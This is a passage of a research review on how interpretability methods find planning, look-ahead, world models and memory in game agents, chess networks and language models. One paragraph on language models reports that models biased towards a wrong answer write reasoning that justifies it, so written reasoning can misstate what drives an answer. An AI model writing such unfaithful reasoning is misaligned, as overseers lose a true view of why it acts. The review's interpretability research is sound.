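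The rule can count as planning even though it is local. Value iteration, a textbook planning method, also repeatedly updates each state from its neighbours. But value iteration computes the expected return of each choice, whereas the activations in this network mainly indicate whether a box and a target can be connected. Bush and colleagues found that the network forms these routes even on boards with no agent. This is evidence of a search for routes, as they argue, but it also suggests that the process doesn't depend on predicting what the agent will gain.

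The network meets Bush and colleagues' definition of planning because it forms routes, drops those that hit obstacles, and acts on those that remain. Search under the stricter 2024 definition is still unproven, because nobody has found the network comparing the predicted outcomes of whole plans. Its choice of which box to push next is unexplained, so that would be a good place to look for such comparisons.

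The two accounts should predict different behaviour in a useful test. Researchers could retrain the network on levels where some squares carry a large penalty, then give it a short route through those squares and a long route around them. A rule that only connects boxes to targets would need a new mechanism to handle the penalties. If training produced one, researchers might be able to tell from its weights whether the network adds up the penalties along a route, as it would if it were comparing returns, or treats the penalised squares as walls.

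### A network shaped like the board

Much of this success depends on the architecture. Each position in the memory corresponds to a square of the board, so researchers can probe a single position for what will happen at its square, and a channel's activations form a picture of the route. The kernels are small and the same everywhere, so a researcher who works out what an extension kernel does at one square knows what it does across the whole board. Sokoban suits this design because a push changes only adjacent squares.

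Bush and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed such a layout, and that this assumption probably won't hold for networks that don't preserve the grid. They found similar maps in DRC networks with one or nine layers, and in a 24-block network with no memory. There, the box map improved over roughly the first ten blocks and the agent map over the first sixteen, so depth may have taken the place of ticks. Recurrence therefore isn't necessary for a plan to form. But all these networks kept the grid, and their preliminary tests on another game used a small version of Pac-Man, which is also played on a grid.

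The LSTM without a grid is a poor comparison because it played much worse than the DRC and did not improve with extra time, so it may not form plans. A fairer test would use a network that plays Sokoban about as well as the DRC but mixes all the squares together in its memory. Probes for box pushes might still work on that network if they used its whole memory, but reading the route from individual channels and kernels would probably be much harder.

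## Look-ahead in a chess network and what overrides it

In the Sokoban network, editing the plan for the boxes usually changed the next move, so the plan was a good guide to behaviour. Another network could work out the right move and then play a different one, so a researcher who had found the algorithm for working out the move would predict the wrong behaviour.

Leela Chess Zero, or Leela, is a chess program built around a neural network. Like the CoinRun network, its network has a policy output and a value output. Leela's value output estimates the chances of a win, a draw and a loss. Normally, a search procedure outside the network uses both outputs to explore positions several moves ahead. But Leela can also play without search, by making the move with the highest policy probability after a single pass through the network. A bot that played this way reached a rating above 2,600 on the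 chess website Lichess, below the best human players but far above most amateurs.

The network is a transformer with one position for each of the 64 squares, where a language model has one for each token. The score of a move depends only on the final activations at the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. *Chessformer* (2026) points out that researchers can therefore attribute activations in this family of networks directly to squares of the board.

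### Evidence of look-ahead

Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024), in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, asked whether the policy looks ahead to future moves within that single pass. In one of their puzzles, White moves a knight to g6, a black pawn has to capture it, and White checkmates by moving a rook to h4. The knight move is good only because of the rook move, which they count as the third move. If the network looks ahead, information about h4 should affect the score of the knight move.

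The dataset started as 900,000 Lichess puzzles, each with a single winning first move, and filtering reduced it to about 22,500. The filtering removed puzzles that a much smaller network could solve, because simple rules of thumb might be enough for those. It also removed puzzles that Leela failed, since there was no reason to expect the network to represent the correct line. The remaining puzzles all had a predictable reply from the opponent, because otherwise nobody could say in advance what the third move should be.

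The patching experiment required pairs of nearly identical boards. For each puzzle, the researchers generated many small changes, such as adding a pawn, and chose one that made Leela unlikely to choose the winning move but barely affected the smaller network. They then copied activations from the altered board into the original run, one square and one layer at a time. At layer 10, patching the square where the third move lands lowered the log odds of the correct move, $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$, by 1.88 on average, enough to turn a probability of 50% into 13%. Even the most influential unrelated square had an average effect of only 0.55.

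One attention head in layer 12 often carries information from the landing square of the third move to the landing square of the first. Jenner and colleagues zeroed the attention entry connecting those two squares, one of about 1.5 million entries in the network. In more than 10% of puzzles, the log odds of the correct move fell by over 1.5. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together had a much smaller effect.

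They also trained a probe to find the third move's landing square from the activations, given the landing square of the first. It was right 92% of the time, compared with 15% for a probe on a network with random weights.

Together, these results are good evidence that the policy uses information about future moves in puzzles of this kind. But the filters favoured sacrifices. The opponent's reply landed on the same square as the first move in 83% of the selected puzzles, compared with 47% of the original ones. The effects were generally weaker in the selected puzzles where the reply landed elsewhere. Jenner and colleagues also followed only one line of play per puzzle, so they did not test whether the network compares lines.

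### Longer lines and alternative moves

In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) traced the same network's look-ahead further. Using patching and probing, Cruz found signs of the fifth move and faint signs of the seventh, which is the player's own fourth move. The probe for the seventh move did only slightly better than one on a random network, so the seventh move is probably close to the limit of the network's look-ahead.

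The mechanism also varied with the type of position. The head in layer 12 mattered most when the opponent captured the piece that had just moved and the third move went to a different square. It also mattered more in lines that led to checkmate, while another head in the same layer mattered more in lines that didn't. In some types of position, no single head had much effect.

To study alternatives, Cruz found 609 puzzles in which Leela's output was split between two first moves. Disrupting the third-move square of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely. Cruz takes this as evidence that the network considers both lines. But the probabilities of all moves add up to one, so making one move less likely raises the probability of the other. The result shows that each first move depends on its own continuation, which could be true even if the network never compared the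 two lines before its output.

*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in a newer Leela network. The researchers split the network's computation into sparse features and, for each of the two leading moves, picked the 100 features that affected it most. The two sets overlapped by only 7% on average, so the network seems to work on rival moves largely in parallel.

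Cruz acknowledges that the experiments can't distinguish planning from sophisticated pattern matching. The Sokoban researchers' test for planning is whether a network forms plans, evaluates them and acts on them. Of these three, evaluation has the weakest evidence in Leela's case.

### Solutions that appear and then disappear

Jenner and colleagues kept only puzzles that Leela solved, so their sample could not include cases where Leela looked ahead but played the wrong move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025; revised November 2026) examines puzzles that Leela fails to solve.

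They used a version of the logit lens, the method that showed which words the web agent would have predicted from each layer. To read out Leela's policy after a given layer, they set the contributions of all later layers to zero and kept only the rescaling steps that the policy output needs. The resulting policies could play whole games. Their ratings rose from 351 before the first layer to about 1,000 in the middle of the network, 1,670 at the second-to-last layer and 2,268 at the end.

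In many puzzles, the correct move was the most probable at some intermediate layer but not in the final output. The researchers call these forgotten puzzles. In one, the correct move, a queen sacrifice, had a probability of 57% at the second-to-last layer, while a quiet pawn move had 9%. In the final output, both had about 36%, and the pawn move was ahead by 0.13 percentage points.

They applied almost the same filters as Jenner and colleagues and compared 8,648 forgotten puzzles with 23,601 solved ones:

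| | Forgotten | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| Correct move's median probability, second-to-last layer | 26.2% | 46.9% |
| Correct move's median probability, final output | 15.9% | 79.5% |
| Best probe accuracy for the third move | 79% | 90% |
| Average predicted chance of winning, before the correct move | 21.6% | 63.0% |
| Average predicted chance of winning, after the correct move | 75.6% | 88.6% |

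Look-ahead seems to work in much the same way in the forgotten puzzles. Patching the third move's landing square had an unusually large effect in the same layers as before. Zeroing the single attention entry again lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. The effects were somewhat smaller than in solved puzzles, which Sandmann and colleagues attribute to the correct move starting with a lower probability, which left less room for it to fall.

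But finding look-ahead in the network doesn't prove that it produced the solution that later disappeared. Early layers tend to favour captures, and 77.9% of the correct first moves were captures, so an early layer could pick the right move just because it was a capture. With 15 intermediate readouts per puzzle, some would also be right by luck.

A better test used 2,068 puzzles in which patching had detected look-ahead and the network ranked the correct move first at the second-to-last layer. Cutting the single attention entry displaced the correct move from first place in 29.9% of them, compared with 9.8% for cutting the head's other 4,095 entries. Also cutting the corresponding entry in a second head raised this to 44.4%. These percentages are lower bounds, because the information can take other routes. The results show that look-ahead sometimes produces a solution that the network then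 drops, though perhaps not in all 8,648 puzzles.

### A preference for safe play

Of the forgotten solutions, 87.3% involved a sacrifice, and in 68.3% of the puzzles Leela played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the late layers favour safe play, which is usually sensible but wrong in these positions.

To measure such preferences, they borrowed concepts from an older version of Stockfish, another chess program, which scored positions with hand-written terms for things like king safety and threats. For a concept $c$ and a position $s$, a layer's preference is the average change in the concept that its policy would bring about:

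$$\Delta c_\ell=\sum_m\pi_\ell(m)\,\big(c(s_m)-c(s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_\ell(m)$ is the probability that layer $\ell$ gives to move $m$, and $s_m$ is the position after that move. Over 10,000 positions from ordinary games, early and middle layers favoured moves that threatened the opponent. Later layers put increasing weight on protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

To steer against this preference, the researchers calculated which direction in the activations would make the final policy give more weight to the opponent's threats, then pushed the second-to-last layer in the opposite direction. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a separate set of 10,000 unfiltered puzzles, the share it solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, with 519 puzzles gained and 129 lost. Steering in random directions helped much less.

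Steering the network towards aggression often restores the correct move, but it could do so without undoing whatever removed the move. In 98.3% of the forgotten puzzles, the solution starts with a capture, a check or a sacrifice, so almost any push towards such moves should help. Steering also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved without it, so it can help even when there is no earlier solution to restore.

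Sandmann and colleagues offer two replies. First, concepts that track these types of move tended to steer better, but the concept for the opponent's threats worked better than this tendency predicts. Second, they steered at layer 2 and followed the correct move through the network in 240 forgotten puzzles that the steering recovered. About three quarters of the improvement appeared only in the final layer, as expected if steering weakens a late override. A further test would use positions in which a tempting sacrifice fails. If steering made Leela play those sacrifices too, it would be adding aggression whether or not the network had found a solution.

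The cause of a single mistake can be easier to find. In a position studied by Lin and colleagues, White could checkmate at once with the queen, but the newer Leela network gave this move a probability of 28.8% and a pawn capture 35.8%. Switching off a feature that detected White's pawn on g2 raised the checkmate's probability to 90.6%, and removing the pawn itself raised it to 91.7%. Lin and colleagues conclude that the network had overvalued defence. The pawn clearly affects the choice, but the reason is less certain, because their tests of the steps between the pawn and the choice changed the moves' probabilities by less than four percentage points.

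### What the value output knows

In 97.0% of forgotten puzzles, the value output gives a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the move Leela played. This alone may not show that the network had identified the better move when it played the other one.

That conclusion goes too far, because the comparison uses boards that the policy never received. The researchers made each move, gave the new position to the network and read the value output. On the original board, the value output puts the chance of winning at 21.6% on average and the chance of losing at 36.3%, so it generally misses the win too. It reflects the win only after the move has been made. The gap in LLM agents is different, because there a probe could rank the options from activations at the moment of choice.

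The training objective doesn't explain the forgotten solutions either. Leela's policy learns to match how often the search visits each move during self-play. When Sandmann and colleagues ran that search on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average. Training on these positions would therefore have taught the network to play the correct move, but they probably never came up in self-play.

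The final layer also helps overall, since the policy's rating falls by about 600 points without it. Forgotten puzzles seem to be a side effect of late processing that corrects more moves than it spoils.

### From mechanism to behaviour

An ablation alone can't predict which move a network will play. As a simplified example, suppose look-ahead adds 2 to the score of a sacrifice, measured relative to the best quiet move, while the late layers subtract 1 in one position and 3 in another. If nothing else affects the score, the network plays the sacrifice in the first position, where the total is 1, and the quiet move in the second, where it is −1. Removing look-ahead lowers the score by 2 in both positions, so the ablation correctly measures look-ahead's contribution, but predicting the move also requires knowing how much the late layers subtract.

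This is consistent with Jenner and colleagues' main claim, which is only that look-ahead affects the output in certain positions. But a network that looks two moves ahead won't necessarily find a checkmate two moves ahead. Of the forgotten puzzles, 45.6% end in checkmate, and about half of those are checkmates two moves ahead. A wrong move also doesn't show that the network lacked the means to find the right one.

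A mechanism's importance can also change while the weights stay the same. Litman (2026), in *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer*, studied Maia-3, a network that imitates human players and takes their skill rating as an input. Litman removed each attention head in turn at ratings from 700 to 2,500. For moves in which a knight attacks the king and queen at once, the average depth of the heads' effects increased by 0.88 layers in an eight-layer network as the rating rose. A shallow head contributed about as much as before, but deeper heads contributed more. A map of the important heads made at a beginner's rating would therefore be incomplete at an expert's rating.

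### Could a classifier do the same?

Image classifiers show a similar pattern. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) attached six small classifiers at different depths of four kinds of image network. In up to about half of the networks' errors, at least one internal classifier had given the correct label. For comparison, the results on the 10,000 unfiltered chess puzzles imply that Leela had found and dropped the solution in about 450 of its roughly 1,140 failures, or 39%.

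The two figures aren't strictly comparable. Kaya and colleagues trained their internal classifiers on the correct labels, so the classifiers may have extracted answers that the rest of the network never used. The chess readout has no trained parts, but it gives the network more chances to be right by luck. Still, a correct intermediate answer can turn into a wrong final one even in a network that doesn't choose a sequence of actions.

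Leela's policy is much like a classifier, since it learns to match a target distribution over moves, and each override happens within one pass. Sequential play therefore doesn't cause the overrides, but it does change what the intermediate answer is about. A classifier's early layers may contain the right label for its input image, whereas Leela's may contain a move whose merit depends on a later rook move. The researchers needed to know how the game should continue to recognize that move as a solution.

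The loop can also correct the mistake. Leela's external search tries the sacrifice and gives the resulting board to the network, whose value output can then show that the position is winning. With a budget of eight positions, the search finds the correct first move in 53.7% of the forgotten puzzles, and with 2,048 it does so in 99.1%.

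## Planning and world models in language models

Leela can often correct a bad first choice by searching, and a language model can do something similar by writing out its options and where each would lead, then reading that text before it acts. When an LLM agent seems to plan, the plan may exist only in the text, or the network may have formed it before it started writing.

There is some evidence that the text a model writes doesn't show all of its reasoning. *What's the plan?* (2026) notes that models biased towards a wrong answer often write reasoning that justifies it, so the answer must already have been influencing the model when the written reasoning began. But a model can settle on an answer early without planning.

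Suppose a language model plays the key-and-door game in text. As it writes "pick up the", its activations may already represent "key", in which case it is anticipating its own words. They may also represent where the door is, which gives it a map of its surroundings. But to plan, the model would have to choose the key because it predicts that the key will open the door. A model could anticipate its words and have a good map and still pick up keys out of habit.

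### Anticipating a word

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents the best-known evidence of anticipation, from a study of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote a second line ending in "rabbit". Features for possible rhyme words became active at the line break, before the model began the second line. When the researchers suppressed these features and activated features for a different word, the line ended differently, and the words before the ending changed to suit it. The same edit at other positions had no effect.

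*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) turned this into a two-part definition. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to choose earlier words that lead up to it. For example, after reading "The capital of Texas", a model may already represent "Austin", and removing this representation may stop it from writing "Austin" later. That would be forward planning only, because the next word would be "is" for any capital.

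They looked for both kinds in five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. One task was to continue "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should write "an" because "accountant" comes next. The two smallest models always wrote "a". Only the largest reliably wrote "an" where it was needed.

To find out why, they used transcoders, which resemble sparse autoencoders but reproduce a feed-forward layer's output from its input. They found features for the planned word, such as "accountant", that were active before the model wrote the article. Switching these features off made "an" less likely in cases the model had got right. Multiplying them by five made "an" more likely in cases it had got wrong, even in the 4- and 8-billion-parameter models. Neither edit had much effect where the right article was "a", which the models write by default.

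The edits had much weaker effects when Hanna and Ameisen froze all the other features, so the "accountant" feature influences the choice of "an" mostly through intermediate steps, not directly. The model might instead treat "an accountant" as a single long word, but this is less plausible for "there is 1 dog left", where they found a similar mechanism. This is good evidence for backward planning, though the plan is only one word long.

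The models rarely made longer plans. Hanna and Ameisen gave them 985 opening lines of couplets, and the largest model completed about 60% with a proper rhyme. Its activations usually showed little sign of an ending when it began the second line. Near the end of that line, it retrieved the rhyming sound from the first line.

They then suppressed the original rhyme sound at the end of the first line and boosted a different one. In the two largest models, the second line ended in the new rhyme about 40% of the time. The words before the ending changed too, but with the new sound still boosted, the model was about as likely to reach the new rhyme from its original wording as from the altered wording. The models therefore showed forward planning but no clear backward planning, except in a few short phrases such as "in the night", where a feature for "night" was active before the phrase began.

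A probe can also read a coming rhyme from a model's activations when that information has no effect on the output. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families at more than ten sizes. Probes could read the rhyme at the line break in all three families, but activation patching showed that only Gemma-3-27B relied on the information at that position. The Qwen models may not need it at the line break if they can retrieve the sound from the first line later.

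Training may explain why planning is so limited in these models. During pretraining, a model that wrongly predicts "a" still receives the correct "an" before it has to predict "accountant", so it is penalized little for failing to plan. Hanna and Ameisen suggest that reinforcement learning on a model's own output creates more pressure to plan, since the model then has to continue from the words it produced. If so, this kind of training could produce planning that ordinary text prediction doesn't. They did not test this, and planning also increased with model size, so results from models of this size may understate planning in larger agents.

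### Predicting a whole response

Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs*, looked much further ahead. They trained small nonlinear probes on a model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it had written anything. The probes predicted six properties of the response:

- its length
- the number of reasoning steps
- which animal would appear in a story
- which option the model would choose after explaining its choice
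- whether its answer would be correct
- whether its verdict on a statement would match the facts

The main experiments covered eight models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and a further comparison covered models from 1.5 to 72 billion. The probes beat chance on all six properties. Within each model family, they did better on the larger models. They also predicted response length far better than the models did when asked to estimate it.

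Dong and colleagues call this planning, but Hanna and Ameisen object that a model that only ever writes "0, 2, 4, 6" would be perfectly predictable without having a plan. Similarly, a maths problem with many parts usually takes many steps of reasoning, so a probe could predict the number of steps from the problem's difficulty. Dong and colleagues accept that they have not shown whether the information the probe detects influences the response.

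They also found that the predictions became less accurate in the middle of a response and improved again near the end. They interpret this to mean that the model starts with an outline, concentrates on local wording, and then returns to the outline. But they trained the probes at the end of the prompt, and such probes may work less well in the middle of a response.

### Stacking blocks

Predicting a response is different from predicting how an action will change the world. Researchers often study predictions about actions with Blocksworld, a puzzle in which a robot arm moves one block at a time to build a given stack. The arm can pick up a block only if the arm is empty and nothing is on top of the block.

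In 2024, Men and colleagues reported signs that fine-tuned 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna considered several Blocksworld moves at once. *A Close Look At World Model Recovery in Supervised Fine-Tuned LLM Planners* (Emami, Qiang and Graf, 2026) points out that this study greatly simplified the task by turning it into a fill-in-the-blank question.

Emami and colleagues had the model write complete plans instead. They fine-tuned Gemma 2, with 9 billion parameters, on three kinds of plan for puzzles with three to five blocks. One kind consisted of random valid moves, another of random moves that never returned to an earlier state, and the third came from a conventional planning program. At a random point in each test plan, they then compared the probabilities that the model gave to every possible next move. These were the results:

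| Training plans | All valid moves ranked above all invalid ones | Goals reached, 3–5 blocks | Goals reached, 6 blocks | Goals reached, 8 blocks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random moves | 80% | 97% | 0% | 0% |
| Random moves, no repeated states | 36% | 99% | 53% | 6% |
| Planning program | 9% | 100% | 59% | 14% |

From the middle layers onward, however, linear probes distinguished valid moves from invalid ones almost perfectly in all three versions, and they still worked well with six to ten blocks. Emami and colleagues conclude that a model may represent which moves are valid even when its output probabilities don't show it.

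The low ranking score of the model trained on the planning program's output has a simpler explanation. Most valid moves don't help build the stack, so a model that has learned to choose useful moves need not give the others a high probability. The ranking therefore measures the policy more than the model's knowledge of the rules. The version with the best ranking score solved none of the larger puzzles.

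The probe results are also limited because the researchers added each candidate move to the prompt and trained the probes on activations from the words of that move. The results therefore show that the model recognizes an invalid move once it has read one, but not that it considers possible moves before choosing. Probes for the state of the puzzle could detect whether the arm was empty but were much worse at detecting which block was on top of which, and planning requires both pieces of information.

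Emami and colleagues also trained versions of the model to write out the changed state after every move. Probes for valid moves did about equally well on these versions as on those that did not write out the state, so the model can track at least some consequences of its moves without writing them down. The researchers did not test whether it uses that information to choose its moves.

### A map of the grid

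In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared an agent's map with its choices. The agent, GPT-OSS-20B, saw a complete grid as text, wrote some reasoning and made one move at a time towards a goal. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares.

A nonlinear probe on activations at the end of the prompt identified what was in each square of the 11-by-11 grids with 75.7% accuracy, compared with 39.1% for a linear probe. The decoded maps placed the agent and the goal within two squares of their true positions on average but were less accurate about walls. The nonlinear probe's accuracy fell from about 75% to 60% after the model had written its reasoning, perhaps because the activations then had more to do with the next move.

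Of the moves that were mistakes on the real grid, an average of 57.9% would have been correct on the decoded map. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many mistakes come from an inaccurate map rather than from a failure to pursue the goal. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the real grid explains the agent's behaviour slightly better than the decoded one does. Averaged over grid sizes, the agent's moves were optimal 86.9% of the time on the real grid and 82.5% on the decoded one. Any map that puts the agent or the goal in the wrong place will also make some bad moves look good. The researchers could check for this by comparing the decoded maps with maps with random errors of the same size.

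They also trained a decoder to predict the agent's next ten moves at once. Before the reasoning, the best version got the first move right 41.5% of the time and the first five all right 7.3% of the time. Random guessing would achieve 25% and 0.1%, but it is a weak baseline because an agent crossing an open grid often repeats the same move. A decoder that detected only the goal's direction could predict several moves correctly without decoding a plan. After the reasoning, accuracy on the first move rose to 66.5%, but longer sequences became harder to decode.

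Preliminary patching experiments did not connect the map to the agent's choices. Copying activations at a single layer, at the positions where the probes had read the map, did not change the move. The move changed only when the researchers patched all layers at once, either at the words describing the grid or just before the move. Patching every layer at the description is close to giving the model a different grid, so it provides little evidence about an internal map.

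The behavioural tests included a real version of the key-and-door game. When a locked door blocked the way, the agent collected the key and reached the goal in all 100 runs. When Arghal and colleagues removed the door, the agent still picked up the useless key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its mistaken moves were towards the key. They suggest that the model may have learned to associate keys with progress in games. If the agent had simply had a habit of collecting keys, it would have picked up the useless key in far more than 17% of runs, but a habit triggered by a door would also fit these results.

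### What a capable agent must know

There is also a mathematical argument that some agents must have a world model. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that anyone who can query a sufficiently capable agent can work out how its environment behaves from the agent's choices alone.

The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, at least two actions and fixed transition probabilities, in which the agent can get from any state to any other. The agent sees the full state and doesn't choose at random. It accepts goals made of up to $n$ steps in sequence, and goals that offer a choice between such sequences. For every goal of this kind, its chance of success is at least $1-\delta$ times the best possible chance. If $P$ is the true probability that an action in one state leads to another, and $\hat{P}$ is the estimate recovered from the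 agent, then

$$|\hat{P}-P|\le\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

For $P=0.7$ and $\delta=0.1$, the error is at most about 0.07 when $n=101$ and 0.02 when $n=1001$. The estimate improves as the agent becomes more reliable or handles longer goals, but its relative error can still be large for rare events.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a door opens 70% of the time when the agent pushes it. The agent must either step left and then have the door open at most $r$ times in ten pushes, or step right and then have it open more than $r$ times. Its first step reveals which outcome it is betting on:

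| $r$ | Chance of at most $r$ openings | Chance of more than $r$ openings | Best first step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | Right |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | Right |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | Left |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | Left |

The best agent switches at $r=7$, which suggests that the door opens about seven times in ten. An imperfect agent may switch slightly early or late, making the estimate less precise. Repeating the procedure for every action in every state recovers the whole model.

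Richens and colleagues tried a version of this on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents failed completely at some goals, so the guarantee did not apply, but the average error still fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals.

They also prove that the result does not hold for agents that pursue only immediate outcomes, since even a perfect one need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. This difference between one-step and multi-step systems depends on the range of goals the agent can achieve. The CoinRun agent acts for many steps but has only one goal, so the theorem does not apply to it.

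Richens and colleagues acknowledge that the theorem does not show that an agent uses its world model to plan. A huge table listing the right first step for every bet would satisfy the theorem. Anyone could recover the 70% from this table, but an agent that looked up its answers there would not be predicting anything.

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) makes this limitation clearer. The paper extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random, provided $\delta<\tfrac12$, and to agents that see only part of the state. The goals in the extended proof have no time limit, so the agent can do as well as possible by choosing the right first step and then moving at random. The only reasoning it needs is to calculate which bet is more likely to succeed.

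The theorem also does not make the world model easy to read. The activations must contain the information, since they determine the policy, but it could be scattered across the network in a form that no simple probe would find. The extraction procedure does not use the activations, and it requires an agent that can handle long and unusual goals. The procedure also recovers how the environment actually behaves, which may differ from what the agent would predict.

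### Separating planning from habit

Luo and colleagues found that agents often fail to act on value estimates that can be decoded with a probe, and the same could be true of maps and predicted moves. To show that a model plans, an experiment has to change what the model predicts will happen and check whether its choice changes accordingly.

Suppose a model plays a text game in which going left leads to a hall and going right leads to a cellar. The hall leads to a red door and the cellar to a blue one. The researchers find activations that represent what lies beyond each room and swap them just before the model chooses its first move. They leave the goal, the rooms and the two moves alone. The effect should depend on the goal:

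| Goal | Usual move | After the swap, if the model plans | After the swap, if it has a habit | If the edit merely favours "right" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red door | Left | Right | Left | Right |
| Blue door | Right | Left | Right | Right |
| Either door | Left or right | No change | No change | Right |

A habit such as "for the red door, go left" doesn't depend on what lies beyond the hall, so the swap should have no effect on it. A planner would have to carry the change back from the doors to the first move. The last column is a check on the edit itself, because an edit that pushes the model towards one move would do so whatever the goal. The test would also need several layouts and wordings, in case the edit worked only for one prompt.

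Running the test with and without written reasoning would help show where the planning happens. If the swap changes the first move even when the model must answer at once, the network can plan without writing. If it changes that move only when the model writes first, the network may hold the facts about the rooms but need the text to combine them.

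## Where an agent keeps its memory

A classifier's answer depends only on its current input, but an agent may walk to a door because of a key it picked up hundreds of steps earlier. To find out what information the agent has at the door, a researcher has to find where it stores the fact that it picked up the key. The current activations may already contain that fact, or the network may still have to retrieve it.

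### What a perfect memory would contain

An agent doesn't have to remember everything. When it sees only part of its surroundings, all that matters about the past is its belief state, the probability of each hidden situation given the history. Two histories that lead to the same belief state support the same predictions and the same best action, so the agent could discard the history and keep the probabilities. After action $a$ and observation $o$, the new belief is

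$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o\mid s',a)\sum_sP(s'\mid s,a)\,b(s)}{\sum_{s''}O(o\mid s'',a)\sum_sP(s''\mid s,a)\,b(s)}$$

The sum in the numerator gives the probability of each state after the action, and the factor $O$ adjusts this for the observation. The denominator makes the probabilities add up to one.

Suppose a robot that can't see is in either a kitchen or an office, with equal probability. It hears a fridge humming 80% of the time in the kitchen and 20% of the time in the office. If it hears the hum, the probability of the kitchen rises to

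$$\frac{0.5\times0.8}{0.5\times0.8+0.5\times0.2}=0.8.$$

The robot then tries to move to the other room, which works nine times in ten. The probability that it is now in the kitchen is $0.8\times0.1+0.2\times0.9=0.26$. If it then hears nothing, the probability falls to

$$\frac{0.26\times0.2}{0.26\times0.2+0.74\times0.8}\approx0.08.$$

The result is different if the robot also heard nothing the first time:

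| History | Kitchen, after the first sound | Kitchen, after the move | Kitchen, after the second sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hum, move, silence | 0.80 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
| Silence, move, silence | 0.20 | 0.74 | 0.42 |

In both cases, the robot has just made the same move and heard nothing, but only in the first case should it be fairly sure that it is in the office.

### Three places to store it

| Store | What researchers can read | What researchers can change |
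|---|---|---|
| Hidden state of a recurrent network | One set of activations per step, using probes | Erase it, edit part of it, or replace it with one from another run |
| Context window of a transformer | The text, and the activations at every position | Rewrite the text, or edit activations at chosen positions |
| Notes and files outside the model | The text, and which notes the agent looks up | Add, delete or rewrite notes |

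A recurrent network computes its hidden state from the new observation and the previous hidden state, so anything it retains from earlier in the run must be in that state, as with the path channels in the Sokoban network. In principle, this information can therefore be recovered from the current activations alone, though a probe may not find it. *Belief-State RWKV for Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* (2026) argues that an ordinary hidden state leaves it unclear where the agent represents its uncertainty. It proposes splitting the memory into an estimate and a measure of that estimate's uncertainty.

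A transformer can attend to its whole context each time it produces a token. Many Atari agents have a much smaller version of this because their input combines the last few frames, which *A Survey of State Representation Learning for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls frame stacking. When an LLM agent picks up a key, that fact may be represented only at the position where the text mentions it. The activations at the latest token may contain no trace of the key until a door appears and an attention head retrieves the fact. A probe at the latest token can therefore miss something that the agent will use ten steps later.

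When an agent keeps its memory in notes and files, even a perfect reading of its activations may miss some of that memory, because the network contains nothing from a note until the agent looks it up. The notes are easy to read, but they may leave out the agent's uncertainty. *Belief Memory* (2026) criticizes existing memory systems for turning partial evidence, such as hints about a user's preferences, into settled conclusions. A robot might write "I am in the office" whether it put the probability at 0.92 or 0.58.

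### Maps in the memory of blind agents

In *Emergence of Maps in the Memories of Blind Navigation Agents* (2023), Wijmans, Savva and colleagues studied recurrent agents that had to find a given point in simulated copies of real houses. The agents had no vision and received only the goal's coordinates and their own position and heading. They could move forward 25 centimetres, turn 10 degrees or stop. In unfamiliar houses, they reached the goal 95% of the time, while agents without memory almost never did.

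To see how far back the memory reached, the researchers rebuilt the hidden state from only the latest $k$ observations. Performance kept improving until $k$ was about 1,000, a span in which the agent travelled 89 metres on average. Starting from a blank memory in the middle of a run differs from the network's training conditions, which might explain part of the drop in performance at smaller $k$. But agents trained with a memory of 256 steps also did worse than those with unlimited memory.

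A linear probe on the agents' hidden state predicted with 98% accuracy whether the last move had ended in a collision, although the agents had no collision sensor. Ten of the hidden state's 3,072 neurons were enough for 96% accuracy.

Wijmans and colleagues also trained a separate network to draw a floor plan from the agent's final memory. Its overlap with the real plan (the shared area divided by the area that either plan covers) averaged 32.5%, compared with 12.5% when the memory came from an untrained network that followed the same path. Some of the detail came from what the drawing network had learned about houses. For example, if the agent had followed one wall, the drawing often included a parallel wall to make a corridor.

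In one experiment, a second agent received the first agent's final memory and began at the same starting point. Its path efficiency was 85%, compared with 63% for the first agent. A second agent with an empty memory is a fairer comparison, and it scored 13 points lower than the one with the transplanted memory. The transplanted memory worked equally well for the return journey, and it let the second agent take shortcuts through places the first had never visited.

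This is strong evidence that the memory contains a usable layout of the house. However, the researchers had trained the second agent to use such memories, so it was in effect a probe. Its success shows what the memory contained, but not how the first agent used it.

The memory was also an incomplete record of the run. The researchers had more trouble decoding the agent's past positions on detours than on the rest of the route. They found no conclusive evidence of similar maps in agents with a depth camera, perhaps because those agents could rely on simpler strategies. An agent can therefore navigate well without a map in its memory that researchers can decode.

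### Belief states in transformers

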